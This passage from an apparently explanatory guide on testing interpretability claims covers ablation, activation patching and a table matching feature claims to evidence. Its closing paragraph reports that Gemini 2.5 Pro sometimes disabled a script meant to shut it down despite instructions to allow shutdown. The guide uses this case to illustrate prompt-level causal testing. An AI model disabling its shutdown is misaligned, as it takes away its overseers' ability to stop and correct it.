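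| To neither | From both | They are necessary but not enough by themselves | Add other features from the same sentences |
| To neither | From neither | They respond to uncertain text but have no detectable effect here | Use them as detectors, or test other tokens and strengths |

Even the first row doesn't show that the features do exactly the same thing in both cases. To test that, the researcher could take the five features' activations from sentences about the model's own doubt and patch them in as the model answers questions on which it is confident. Suppose this raises the share of hedged answers from 10% to 40%. If activations from sentences about Maria's doubt raise it to 38%, the two sets of values are nearly interchangeable for this purpose. If they raise it only to 12%, the two sets differ in an important way that the overlap didn't show, perhaps in how active each feature is.

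All of these results concern the words the model writes. After ablating the features, the researcher should also repeat the test of asking the same question ten times. If the hedges disappear but the answers vary as much as before, the features affect how the model expresses uncertainty rather than how uncertain it is.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

Researchers often describe a feature with a short verb phrase, and each phrase commits them to different evidence.

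| Claim | Evidence it needs | Must the researcher alter activations? |
|---|---|---|
| "Fires on boats" | Activations on varied texts about boats and on near misses, such as texts about lorries, at low activations as well as high ones | No |
| "Predicts the word 'harbour'" | An association that holds on new texts, allowing for how many features the researcher searched and how common the word is | No |
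| "Is made to fire by the word 'ferry'" | Edits to the text that change the word and little else, with the activation recorded each time | No |
| "Changes the output when altered" | Ablation, patching or steering that has more effect than matched controls, with the strength, tokens and prompts stated | Yes |
| "Is ordinarily used for predicting 'harbour'" | Activity on ordinary text where the model predicts "harbour", and a lower probability of "harbour" when the researcher removes the feature there or patches in a natural value | Yes |

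A feature can meet the claim in a later row without meeting those in earlier rows. For example, altering the PolarBERT feature that failed validation clearly changes the output, although nobody has a good description of what the feature fires on. The last claim should always name the output, since PolarBERT's feature for bright, clean events matters for predicting errors but not directions.

Some causal claims don't concern features, and changing the prompt may be enough to test them. Google DeepMind's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even when it was instructed to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning and suspected that the model was confused by instructions both to finish a set of problems and to accept being shut down before the end. They rewrote the prompt to make clear that shutdown took priority,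 and the model then complied every time. That experiment supports a claim about the effect of the instructions. To claim that a particular feature carried the conflict between them, the team would also have needed to intervene on that feature.
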